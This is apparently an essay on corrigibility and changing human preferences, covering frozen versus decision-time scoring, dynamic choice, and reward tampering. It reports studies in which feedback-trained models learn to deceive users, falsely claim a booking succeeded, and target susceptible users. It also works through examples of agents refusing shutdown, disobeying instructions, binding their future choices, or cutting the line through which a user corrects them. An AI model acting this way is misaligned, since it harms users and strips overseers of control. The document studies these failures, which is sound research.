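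If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, initial reward favours showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he later returned to his natural state by chance, the AI would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. The paper's term for this is reward lock-in. Its more ordinary example is a therapy chatbot trained on what a user, Charlie, wants at the outset. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may go on encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

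An agent may also act to prevent a human from changing their mind. In a hypothetical cooperative cooking game, a robot helps a human who cares about the score and about delivering plates, but not about delivering onions. Delivering an onion would make the human start to enjoy it and prefer a division of labour with fewer plates. A robot that maximises initial reward would block the human from putting an onion in the pot, even when adding it would raise the score.

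Initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate living as a poet. The assistant rates everything by his original ambition, so it encourages him to take up poetry and then to keep at it, even though he now rates each further step at −10. The assistant aims to make him a poet, and the shift in his preferences is a side effect in the sense described earlier. According to the paper, similar examples can make the person's later ratings arbitrarily low.

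These objections apply fully to a frozen score. A decision-time score, which isn't among the eight objectives, uses the new preferences when the agent chooses again. But an appendix to the paper considers an agent that replans at every step and rates everything in its new plan by the person's current preferences. The appendix's results allow a direct comparison.

| Example | First decision, under either score | After the change, frozen score | After the change, refreshed score |
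|---|---|---|---|
| Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and reverts by chance | Show conspiracy theories | Show them again | Do nothing |
| Derek starts out ambitious and becomes an unhappy poet | Encourage poetry | Keep encouraging it | Stop |
| A reader starts out fond of clickbait and becomes disillusioned | Show clickbait | Keep showing it | Show ordinary news |

Refreshing the score affects what happens after a person changes their mind, but not the first decision. If Derek's ambition came back when he gave up poetry, the assistant would start encouraging him again, and the cycle could repeat. Refreshing doesn't help Bob either if he never reverts by chance. As Carroll and colleagues note, periodically relearning someone's preferences may achieve little, because a person who is already locked in may ask to stay that way. The robot in the cooking game would still block the first onion,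 since the human currently prefers to keep the plates.

### Whether the paper's conclusion covers a refreshed score

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either tend to lead to undesirable influence or are impractically cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Designers face a trade-off between restricting AI systems to unambiguous improvements, which may amount to very little, and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

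Their argument consists of toy examples, each showing that some objective can fail. By that standard, a refreshed score fails too, because an agent using it encourages Derek, serves clickbait to a reader who hasn't yet tired of it, and keeps a converted Bob converted. However, refreshing the score answers the complaint that the agent overrides people who have changed their minds, and the agent no longer holds Derek to a life he has come to hate.

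The examples also omit part of what a decision-time score can include. Unlike the reward functions in a DR-MDP, $V(h;\theta_t)$ can directly rate the change from one set of preferences to another. If Derek would object at the outset to becoming someone who hates his own life, the poetry plan's decision-time value falls, perhaps enough to rule it out. If he has considered this and still wants to be a poet, the score will favour encouraging him. Many people would side with Derek, although the authors mark that outcome as undesirable. They describe such marks as normative judgements with which readers may disagree.

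They also argue more generally against looking for one right formula. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. The tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and the energised Diana rates it at 100. These are the same numbers as in Bob's case, so any formula that depends only on the mathematical structure must treat nudging Diana and converting Bob alike. Yet many people would approve of the nudge but not the conversion.

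A decision-time score based on these numbers favors leaving both of them alone. It would treat them differently only if Diana held some further preference while tired, such as a wish to be the kind of person who exercises. The authors accept that their argument depends on leaving out such information, but reply that eliciting everything relevant will be very hard in practice and that two such cases could easily yield the same learned numbers. That is a serious problem for anyone estimating $\theta_t$, but it doesn't show that the two people's actual preferences are the same.

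### Systems trained on people's reactions

Whether training finds the kind of influence in these examples is an empirical question. Exploiting a preference is also different from changing it. If a chatbot flatters someone who already enjoys flattery, it raises its rating without changing what she wants, so the shift term is zero. Replacing $\theta_T$ with $\theta_t$ in the score would not by itself stop the flattery.

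A large production test shows exploitation without evidence of changed preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to attract "Love" reactions from users. Its developers randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts. Giving predicted reactions more weight in training produced more "Love" reactions. But the version with the greatest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, presumably because people respond warmly to a friendly goodbye.

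In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On simulated social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Such deception can work by changing what people believe about a product or candidate without changing what they want from it. It would then count as a change in $\theta$ only if $\theta$ is defined broadly enough to include beliefs.

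Part of the problem is that ratings record preferences imperfectly. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined data from 1,396 people who had stated how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. People who prioritised a quality tended to prefer the models that other people thought had more of it. But when the quality was measured from the text itself, they showed no such preference for the higher-scoring responses. A system that learns from ratings may therefore pick up features that nobody said they wanted, regardless of when the ratings were made.

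Other recent experiments measure changes in preferences themselves, though developers hadn't trained the AI systems to cause those changes. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to an AI every day for a month. The proportion who would choose a human to share personal matters with fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among those assigned to personal conversations, it fell from 82.6% to 72.3%, significantly more than among those assigned to impersonal topics. The comparison between groups is better evidence than either drop alone, which could have other causes.

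Some shifts in preferences fade quickly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that brief conversations with commercial language models moved people's stated values towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, relative to a control group. By the next task, the difference had shrunk almost to zero. A system that uses a future-time score and collects its ratings straight after a conversation would therefore consult people when their values had shifted most. A decision-time score has a similar weakness if the agent makes its next decision then.

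Over longer periods, some preferences appear quite stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up people who had written down in 2023 how they wanted AI models to behave. About two years later, 92.0% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences, although 76.0% had increased their use of AI models. Seeing their words again may have encouraged them to agree, and preferences about chatbots may be steadier than preferences about what to eat or whom to confide in. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence on how personalised language models shape people, and that some earlier work covered only short periods.

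Simulations can run for longer, but their users are also models. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films and came to rate overrepresented genres more highly, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The experiment used recommendations fixed in advance, so it shows how a system could influence preferences but doesn't show that one learned to do so.

### Earlier experiments on learned manipulation

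*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists training for human approval as one possible source of manipulation, since an authoritative tone can lead people to approve of incorrect answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Over repeated rounds, they had the model talk with simulated users, who gave it a thumbs up or thumbs down, and trained it on that feedback. The experiments used 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

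In the therapy setting, users said they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. In the political setting, it learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions. In both settings, the model exploited what users already wanted or believed.

The advice setting comes closer to changing preferences. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would go ahead. The simulation then gave those users a good experience, which improved their later ratings. The score therefore rewarded the model for leading users to a choice they were later glad they had made, as in Bob's case. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

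In the fourth setting, a booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs down if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. A decision-time score that correctly valued the whole history would reject the false claim, because the user wanted a ticket and doesn't have one. The main fault with the false claim is using the user's reaction to measure what happened. Talking the user out of the trip, however, lowers the value she places on the missing ticket, so a future-time score could reward it even with perfect information about the booking.

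Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the researchers also made only some users susceptible and put clues about their personalities in the background text. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while it behaved properly with almost everyone else.

Adding safety data during training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

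## The time inconsistency that decision-time scoring removes and the kind it creates

Scoring plans by people's later preferences can give an agent a reason to change those preferences. It can also give the agent a reason to keep putting off what people asked for, even if their preferences never change.

### Preparing today and complying tomorrow

Suppose Mara, the baker, asks an AI agent to answer her customers' letters every day from Monday to Friday. Each day the agent can comply, by answering the letters, or prepare, by spending the day on a better filing system. Let $a_k$ be the agent's alignment on day $k$, meaning how well its conduct that day matches Mara's preferences that day. Complying gives $a_k = 5$, or $a_k = 6$ if the agent prepared the day before. Preparing gives $a_k = 0$, because the letters go unanswered.

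Now suppose the agent values only its alignment at strictly later times. On day $t$ it ranks plans by

$$E\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} a_k \mid \pi\right]$$

which leaves out day $t$ itself.

| Day of the choice | Days that count | Comply every day | Prepare today, then comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday to Friday | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 6 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 21 |
| Tuesday | Wednesday to Friday | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 6 + 5 + 5 = 16 |
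| Wednesday | Thursday and Friday | 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| Thursday | Friday | 5 | 6 |

On Monday, the best plan is to prepare once and comply from Tuesday onwards. Preparing again on Tuesday looks like a mistake, since it would lose Tuesday's 6 and add only 1 to Wednesday. But when Tuesday arrives, Tuesday's conduct no longer counts, so the agent prepares again and plans to comply on Wednesday. By Friday it has answered nothing, and it has no reason to start because no later day remains. If the job had no last day, the agent would postpone the letters forever.

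The agent is dynamically inconsistent, because it abandons Monday's plan on Tuesday even though it has learned nothing and Mara wants the same thing as before. The agent would prepare even if a day of filing improved the next day's work by only 0.01, because neglecting today's letters doesn't lower its score.

Whether the postponement stops depends on the weight $w$ that the score gives to today's conduct. On Monday, complying adds $5w$ to the score and preparing adds 1 by improving Tuesday's work, so the agent prepares only if $w$ is below 1/5. A decision-time score covers the whole history, including today, and Mara cares about each day's letters equally, so $w$ is 1. On Monday, complying all week therefore scores 25 and preparing first scores 21, so the agent answers the letters. On Tuesday it has the same reason to answer them again.

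Preparation can still be worthwhile under this score. If a day of filing added 7 to the value of the next day's work instead of 1, preparing on Monday and complying on Tuesday would total 12, compared with 10 for two ordinary days. Tuesday's work would then be worth 12. Preparing again would give up that 12 for a gain of 7 on Wednesday, so the agent would answer the letters as planned.

An agent can also care only about a fixed later date without being inconsistent. If it cared only about Friday's work, it would prepare on Thursday and comply on Friday. The endless postponement happens because "later" moves forward with the agent. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* promises that people will "ultimately wind up in control", but an agent that always counts only what comes after the present day could keep postponing the day it hands back control.

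The would-be saver described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the present too much weight, while the agent makes the opposite mistake of giving it none.

### Disobeying once to obey more later

Another agent might add up its alignment over all the days, including today. This is the real-time reward that Carroll and colleagues studied, and it doesn't lead to endless postponement. It is also dynamically consistent, because by Wednesday the ratings for Monday and Tuesday are fixed and the same for every remaining plan, so they can't change how those plans rank.

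The agent may still disobey. Suppose Mara tells it on Monday to leave her email settings alone, but changing them would raise its alignment score on each of the four later days from 5 to 7. Obeying scores 5 every day, for a total of 25. Disobeying scores 0 on Monday and 28 over the rest of the week, so the agent changes the settings. It then follows her instructions perfectly through Friday, as it planned.

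A request to shut down can produce a larger conflict. Suppose Mara asks the agent on Monday to shut down for the week, and it correctly predicts that from Tuesday she will want her letters answered. If each idle day from Tuesday on counts as 0, obeying scores 5 in total and refusing scores 20.

A decision-time score handles these cases differently because it weighs Monday's disobedience by how much Mara minds it on Monday. Changing the settings gains 8 points over the later days, so the agent obeys if she minds the disobedience by more than 8 points. If she minds it less, perhaps because she gave the instruction without knowing what the settings could do, a decision-time score also favours disobedience. The agent could avoid much of this conflict by telling her before it acts.

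The philosopher Goldstein explores a related design in a draft on corrigibility. His agent can change its utility function and aims to maximise expected satisfaction across its present and future utility functions. Such an agent has some reason to accept a new goal, since satisfying that goal already counts towards what it maximises. But adding up satisfaction over time also lets a large gain later outweigh a loss now, unless another rule forbids it.

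### An order for apples, then oranges

Decision-time scoring is dynamically consistent as long as the principal's preferences stay the same and the agent accounts for what has already happened when it rates plans later. When her preferences change, the agent's ranking of plans can change too. The blog post *why should corrigible agents favor the present* gives a simple example in which someone tells an agent on Monday to buy apples every week and on Tuesday to buy oranges instead.

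In an invented version of the problem, Mara needs one delivery of fruit for her bakery. On Monday the agent can pay a set-up fee of 3 to a specialist apple supplier, and on Tuesday it chooses the fruit. If it pays the fee, apples are worth 10 by Mara's Monday preferences and 4 by her Tuesday preferences. If it doesn't, they are worth 5 and 2. Oranges are worth 2 and 8 either way.

| Course of events | Value by Monday's preferences | Value by Tuesday's preferences |
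|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee, buy apples | 10 − 3 = 7 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Pay the fee, buy oranges | 2 − 3 = −1 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Don't pay, buy apples | 5 | 2 |
| Don't pay, buy oranges | 2 | 8 |

By Monday's preferences, paying the fee and buying apples is best, so an agent that ignores the coming change pays. On Tuesday it uses Mara's new preferences, by which oranges after the fee are worth 5 and apples only 1, so it switches to oranges. That outcome is worth −1 by Monday's preferences and 5 by Tuesday's. If the agent had waited and bought oranges without paying the fee, the values would have been 2 and 8.

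So the agent has done worse by both sets of preferences. It got −1 instead of 2 on Monday's scale and 5 instead of 8 on Tuesday's, so the comparison doesn't require converting Monday's ratings to Tuesday's scale. The waste is the fee the agent paid for an advantage in apples that it never used.

A time-inconsistency-ignoring (TI-ignoring) agent plans without considering that its later choices will follow a different score. A TI-considering agent takes this into account. Only the TI-ignoring agent pays the fee when the change is certain.

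### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers of dynamic choice, the study of decisions spread over time, have long discussed the same problem using the story of Ulysses and the sirens. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then sail home. But he predicts that if he is free when he hears them, he will want to stay on their island. Being tied to the mast as he sails past would be humiliating, but it would get him home.

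A naive chooser assumes it can follow any path through the decisions ahead and starts along the one that looks best now. Naive Ulysses leaves himself untied, intending to sail home, but stays on the island. The TI-ignoring agent makes the same mistake when it pays the fee for apples it won't buy.

A sophisticated chooser plans backwards. She predicts what she will choose at the last decision, removes the options she won't take, and then chooses among what remains. A sophisticated Ulysses, for example, has himself tied up. A sophisticated agent buying Mara's fruit predicts that it will choose oranges on Tuesday whatever happens on Monday. By Monday's preferences, oranges are worth −1 with the fee and 2 without it, so the agent waits. It would also have a reason to bind its later self to apples if the downside of doing so were small enough.

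A resolute chooser makes a plan and sticks to it even when her later preferences favour something else. A resolute Ulysses would sail past the Sirens without being tied to the mast. A resolute agent would pay the fee on Monday and buy apples on Tuesday, as an agent whose score was frozen on Monday would.

| Approach | Monday | Tuesday | By Monday's preferences | By Tuesday's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
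| Naive | Pay the fee | Oranges | −1 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | Wait | Oranges | 2 | 8 |
| Resolute | Pay the fee | Apples | 7 | 1 |

Both other approaches avoid the waste. Resoluteness is better by Monday's preferences and worse by Tuesday's, so the numbers alone aren't enough to choose between them. But for an agent that is supposed to be corrigible, buying apples after Mara has asked for oranges is a serious failing.

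An agent usually won't be certain that the principal will change her mind. Let $q$ be the probability that Mara comes to prefer oranges. For an agent that foresees its own switch, the expected value by Monday's preferences is $7(1-q) - q = 7 - 8q$ if it pays the fee and $5(1-q) + 2q = 5 - 3q$ if it waits, so it should pay if $q$ is below 0.4. If it pays at $q = 0.1$ and Mara does change her mind, the fee was a reasonable gamble that failed. A naive agent would pay even at $q = 0.9$.

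### When sticking to the plan might be right

The case for resoluteness comes mainly from work on people pursuing their own aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have each argued that adopting a plan can affect what is rational later, even when the payoffs stay the same.

Gauthier and McClennen judge a way of deliberating by how well it serves a person's concerns overall. They apply this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness, and the money arrives before the toxin is due to be drunk. Someone who knows she will have no reason to drink once she has the money may be unable to form the intention, and so won't get the money. A resolute person can form it,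 collect the money and drink. Many philosophers find it absurd to call drinking the toxin rational.

An agent with a refreshed decision-time score would face a similar difficulty if a supplier offered Mara a discount only if the agent sincerely intended to buy apples on Tuesday. If the agent expects her to want oranges by then, it can't sincerely intend to buy apples.

Bratman's view leaves more room for Mara's change of mind. He thinks there is rational pressure to stick to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, but he also considers how a person will see things when the plan is finished. Someone who abandons her savings plan for an indulgence will probably regret it. But if Mara still prefers oranges after the delivery, she will regret the apples, so Bratman's concern with regret gives the agent no reason to insist on them, though it might if Tuesday's preference is a passing craving.

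An agent can also be resolute in a modest way that overrides nobody, by keeping to its plan when two options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If Mara can't rank apples against oranges, an agent might pay for the apple supplier on Monday and then pick oranges on Tuesday, wasting the fee even though her preferences haven't changed. Keeping to the plan prevents this. The formula for $S_t$ leaves out this problem because it gives every history a number, which assumes that Mara can compare them all.

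These arguments are harder to apply when an AI agent makes the plan and Mara lives with the result than when one person does both. Mara may resolve to resist a temptation and want help, but the agent's own resolve to buy apples gives her no reason to accept them.

### A change of mind or a mistake

The agent is not necessarily irrational just because its ranking reverses overnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes rationality at a time from rationality over time, and some philosophers criticise Ulysses only for failing at rationality over time. Being tied to the mast was a wise choice given what he predicted, but his whole sequence of choices was worse than sailing home freely. Miller and Yampolskiy, in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, likewise argue that an artificial general intelligence that expects to disagree with its future self would not necessarily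 be irrational, though they think such disagreement makes alignment harder.

An agent serving someone else has a simpler defence. If a human assistant set out to buy apples and came back with oranges because Mara had phoned to change the order, nobody would call the assistant's values incoherent. The agent's ranking likewise reverses because Mara's does. Its mistake in the fruit order was to pay the fee while ignoring a predictable change, and better planning can correct that without tying the agent to Monday's preferences.

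This defence is less convincing when Mara's own reversal looks like a lapse, as the would-be saver's does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such reversals to the way people discount later rewards. Suppose someone divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A reward of 6 in ten days is worth about 0.55 to her, and a reward of 10 in twelve days about 0.77, so she prefers to wait for the larger one. Ten days later, the smaller reward is worth 6 to her and the larger about 3.3, so she takes the smaller one. An agent that follows her preferences at each decision will help her plan to wait and then help her give in, unless she still wants it to hold her to her plan.

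New information can also change an order without any change in preferences. Suppose on Monday there is a 1/4 chance that the apple crop is bruised, bruised apples are worth 0, and Mara's preferences will not change. The agent will know whether the crop is bruised before it chooses the fruit. Paying the fee has an expected value of $\frac{3}{4} \times 7 + \frac{1}{4} \times (-1) = 5$, because the agent can still buy oranges if the apples are bad. Waiting has an expected value of $\frac{3}{4} \times 5 + \frac{1}{4} \times 2 = 4.25$. If the agent pays and the crop is bruised, it buys oranges and the result is again −1 by Monday's preferences, but this time the switch was part of Monday's plan, so the agent is dynamically consistent.

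New information changes a plan's score by changing the probabilities of histories, while a change of preferences does so by changing $V(h;\theta)$, the value given to each history. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether Monday's Mara would have ordered oranges if she had known what Tuesday's Mara knows. *why should corrigible agents favor the present* suggests that the person ordering fruit might have learned about a sale on oranges, in which case the answer could well be yes.

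A later preference isn't always better informed than an earlier one. The post gives the example of a student who has forgotten things over the summer break. So when two commands conflict, which one has authority can't depend only on which came from the better-informed person.

### How often people change their answers

In practice, an agent sees only people's answers and actions, and an answer can change without any real change in preferences. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens in a difficult moral choice. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including their number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and their time spent waiting.

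The main results come from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed the attention checks. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled to make them harder to remember.

Keswani and colleagues found that, on average, people went against their own more common choice in 6 to 20% of repeated answers. Even someone who chose at random could not score above 50% on this measure. Answers were steadier when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient than when the facts were evenly divided. People were less consistent if they weighed more facts or, to a smaller extent, took longer to answer, so carelessness alone does not explain the changes.

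The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). This suggests some people gradually changed how they made the decision, as well as giving an occasional odd answer.

Participants with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, and it is unclear why. They might have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should probably ignore the change. Or they might have been working out what they thought mattered, in which case it should give their later answers more weight. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone often can't settle this and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

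An error rate of 6 to 20% is substantial for a refreshed decision-time score if the agent relies on one answer at a time. Asking more than once helps if the mistakes are independent. With a 20% error rate, the majority of three answers is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of five about 6%. But if the agent gathers those answers over several weeks and the person really does change their mind, the old answers can outnumber the new ones. It would do better to ask several times in one day, or to ask why the answer has changed, before it pays another set-up fee.

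The instability affected predictions too. Keswani and colleagues trained models on some of each person's choices and tested them on the held-out ones. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher among people who were unstable on both measures than among those who were stable on both. For the unstable group, predictions also tended to get worse as the number of questions between the training data and the predicted choice increased.

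These figures may not carry over to other decisions. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and doctors might answer more consistently. The study also lasted only days or weeks, and preferences could change more over longer periods.

### Conflicting preferences in one person

A person can also seem to change her mind because two processes guide her behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models someone using a recommender system or chatbot this way. Her considered judgement ("system 2") determines whether she engages with what the algorithm offers, and her impulses ("system 1") determine how long she stays. Her interests are fixed throughout a session, but the algorithm tries to maximise her engagement.

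In one of his examples, a woman wants calm music while she works. She also likes a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening longer. An algorithm that learns from listening time will recommend the singer, even though she would get more from the calm music.

She can steer the algorithm by sometimes refusing the singer's songs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these songs keep her listening for 20 minutes on average and calm music keeps her listening for 5. If she accepts the singer's songs with probability $f$, recommending them yields an expected $20f$ minutes, so calm music becomes the better recommendation only if $f$ is below 1/4. She would have to refuse the singer's songs more than three times out of four, even though she likes them.

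Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. In a simplified version, suppose a session with the singer is worth 2 to her, a session of calm music is worth 3, and one refusal is enough to change the recommendations. By refusing, she loses 2 now and gains 1 in each later session, so she comes out ahead only from the third later session. Shirali proves that his full model also has a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can align the algorithm with their interests, while the others end up aligned with the algorithm's objective.

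A signal that takes a little effort to send can shorten that horizon. If the woman could listen to the song and still show her disapproval with an extra click that lowered her payoff by 0.5, she would be better off overall after one later session. This is a theoretical result about an algorithm that already knows how its users behave, so it doesn't show how well such a signal would work on a real platform.

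In the model, fixing the date of a decision-time score doesn't fully determine $\theta_t$. At the same moment, the woman's listening time favours the singer and her considered judgement favours calm music. Shirali treats the considered judgement as her true interest, and a designer who wants to do the same can't read $\theta_t$ from listening time alone. The designer also needs to record the context. When the woman relaxes in the evening, she may really want to hear the singer, and an agent that ignores the context will infer that she has changed her mind. If $\theta_t$ includes her preference for calm music at work and the singer at home, it stays the same from afternoon to evening.

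## Whether the agent tries to preserve today's score

When Mara changes her mind overnight, her agent scores plans differently. An agent that foresees this on Monday can plan around the change, as a sophisticated chooser does, or try to prevent it. It might sign a contract that limits its later choices, edit its own program, or keep Mara from changing her mind.

### Binding the Tuesday agent

By Monday's preferences, paying the supplier's fee and buying apples was worth 7, while waiting and buying oranges was worth 2. Suppose the agent can also sign a contract on Monday, at a cost of 1, that forces it to buy apples on Tuesday. Paying the fee and signing is worth 6 by Monday's preferences. By Tuesday's preferences, it is worth 0, while waiting is worth 8.

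A TI-considering agent that is certain Mara will switch to oranges scores signing at 6 and waiting at 2, so it signs. Only the process term can make it wait, and only if Monday's Mara would subtract more than 4 points for losing her choice.

A TI-ignoring agent never signs. It assumes it will buy apples on Tuesday anyway, so the contract looks like a waste of 1. It pays the fee and then switches to oranges, as before.

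If the agent isn't sure that Mara will switch, the charge needed to keep it from signing is smaller.

| Chance that Mara switches | Pay the fee, don't sign | Wait | Pay the fee and sign | Charge that prevents signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 6 | None needed |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 6 | More than 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 6 | More than 2.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 6 | More than 4 |

Without any charge, the agent signs whenever the chance of a switch is above 1/8. Its reason to sign is strongest when Mara is most likely to want something else. The charge also has to grow with the stakes. If every value and cost were a hundred times larger, the charge would have to exceed 400, but Mara's wish to keep her options open might not grow with the size of the order.

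### Rating the future by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same problem for reinforcement learning agents, which maximise a reward that a program usually calculates from the state of the world. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ the program's settings at step $t$. A standard agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ over future steps, so it can increase this sum by changing the settings instead of the world.

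They credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with a remedy from 2007, which he proposed for agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. At step $k$, the agent simulates possible futures and rates all of them by the reward function it has at that moment. It maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

where $m$ is the last step. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, with RF standing for reward function. It resembles a decision-time score, but it adds up the values of separate states, and the preferences it uses are in a program.

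An earlier account, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), describes agents that rate simulated futures by the "current or initial" reward function. The two functions are the same at the first decision. After the user updates the program, an agent that still uses the initial function has a frozen score and ignores the update.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

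$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

where each setting is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip a setting itself by standing on a special tile.

| Agent | Best behaviour on the grid |
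|---|---|
| Standard agent | Sets both settings to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering, current-RF | Avoids the user and the special tiles, and collects rocks |
| TI-ignoring, current-RF | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |

So rating the future by the current reward function stops the agent from making its own reward easier to earn, but doesn't by itself make the agent accept correction. The TI-considering agent protects a goal its user regards as a mistake.

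### Why one agent resists correction and the other doesn't

Everitt and colleagues prove general results using causal influence diagrams, which are networks where squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its reward. This test can only rule reasons out, because the agent may have nothing to gain even when such a path exists.

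For a TI-considering agent, the important path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3$$

The agent's first action affects its next reward function, which determines its next action. That action affects the state of the world, which the first reward function scores. This is a precise version of Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that an agent will want to keep its goal because its future actions will then continue to serve that goal.

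The diagram treats the agent at each step as a separate player, since each may have a different goal. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study a related case in which an agent changes its plans over time because of how it discounts later rewards. They prove that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows this about itself, so being TI-considering is a coherent way to plan, at least in their setting.

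A TI-ignoring agent plans as if $\Theta_2$ had no effect on $A_2$, which breaks the path. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

The proofs need up to three assumptions about the reward function. It is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It is uninformative if it carries no extra information about what will happen next. It is state-based if it values only states of the world, not which reward function comes later.

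If all three hold, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have for influencing its reward function is to preserve it. Here, a preserved function may still change, as long as whatever is best by the later function is also best by the earlier one. If Mara came to like oranges more than she used to but still preferred apples, her agent would have no reason to prevent the change.

A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function, as long as the function is private and state-based. This holds even if the function is informative, because the agent plans as if it won't look at later reward functions.

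The assumptions are easy to violate. If the reward function isn't private, an agent might change it to convince others that it will cooperate. If the function is informative, a TI-considering agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

### The channel through which people correct the agent

Everitt and colleagues prove that a TI-ignoring agent gains nothing by changing its reward function or by preventing changes to it, but they don't prove that it will leave the function alone or keep itself open to correction.

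The successful outcome on the grid depends partly on the layout. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting position and there is a wall to the right, so the shortest route to the rocks crosses the user's tile. If the user stood in a far corner, a TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. It would also walk over a special tile if one were on its route.

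Suppose Mara can change her order only by phone, and on Monday the line breaks. A TI-ignoring agent expects to get 7 whether or not the phone works, so it wouldn't give up 0.1 to repair the line or to cut a working one. But it would cut the line if doing so saved 0.1 on the delivery. Everitt and colleagues leave such side effects to later work. Byrnes had noticed the same gap in the indifference method, which apparently wouldn't lead an agent to repair a broken off-switch.

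A TI-considering agent would prefer the broken line, since Mara could no longer switch it from apples to oranges. This design has the advantage of protecting the agent's reward function from accidents and outside meddling. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the two designs depends on whether this protection matters more than letting the user make changes. The learning algorithm may already determine which design the agent has. They suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions an agent actually goes on to take, may be TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes the best action at every later step, may be TI-ignoring.

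A process term can give a TI-ignoring agent the missing reason to protect the phone line. If Monday's Mara assigns 1 point to being able to reach the agent, it will give up 0.1 to repair the line. Her preference is about a state of the world, so the proof still applies. The proof no longer applies if she prefers that the agent follow whatever she comes to want, because the score then depends on her later preferences and isn't state-based. The agent then has a reason to influence what it will follow, though that influence could be welcome, such as keeping its record of her wishes up to date.

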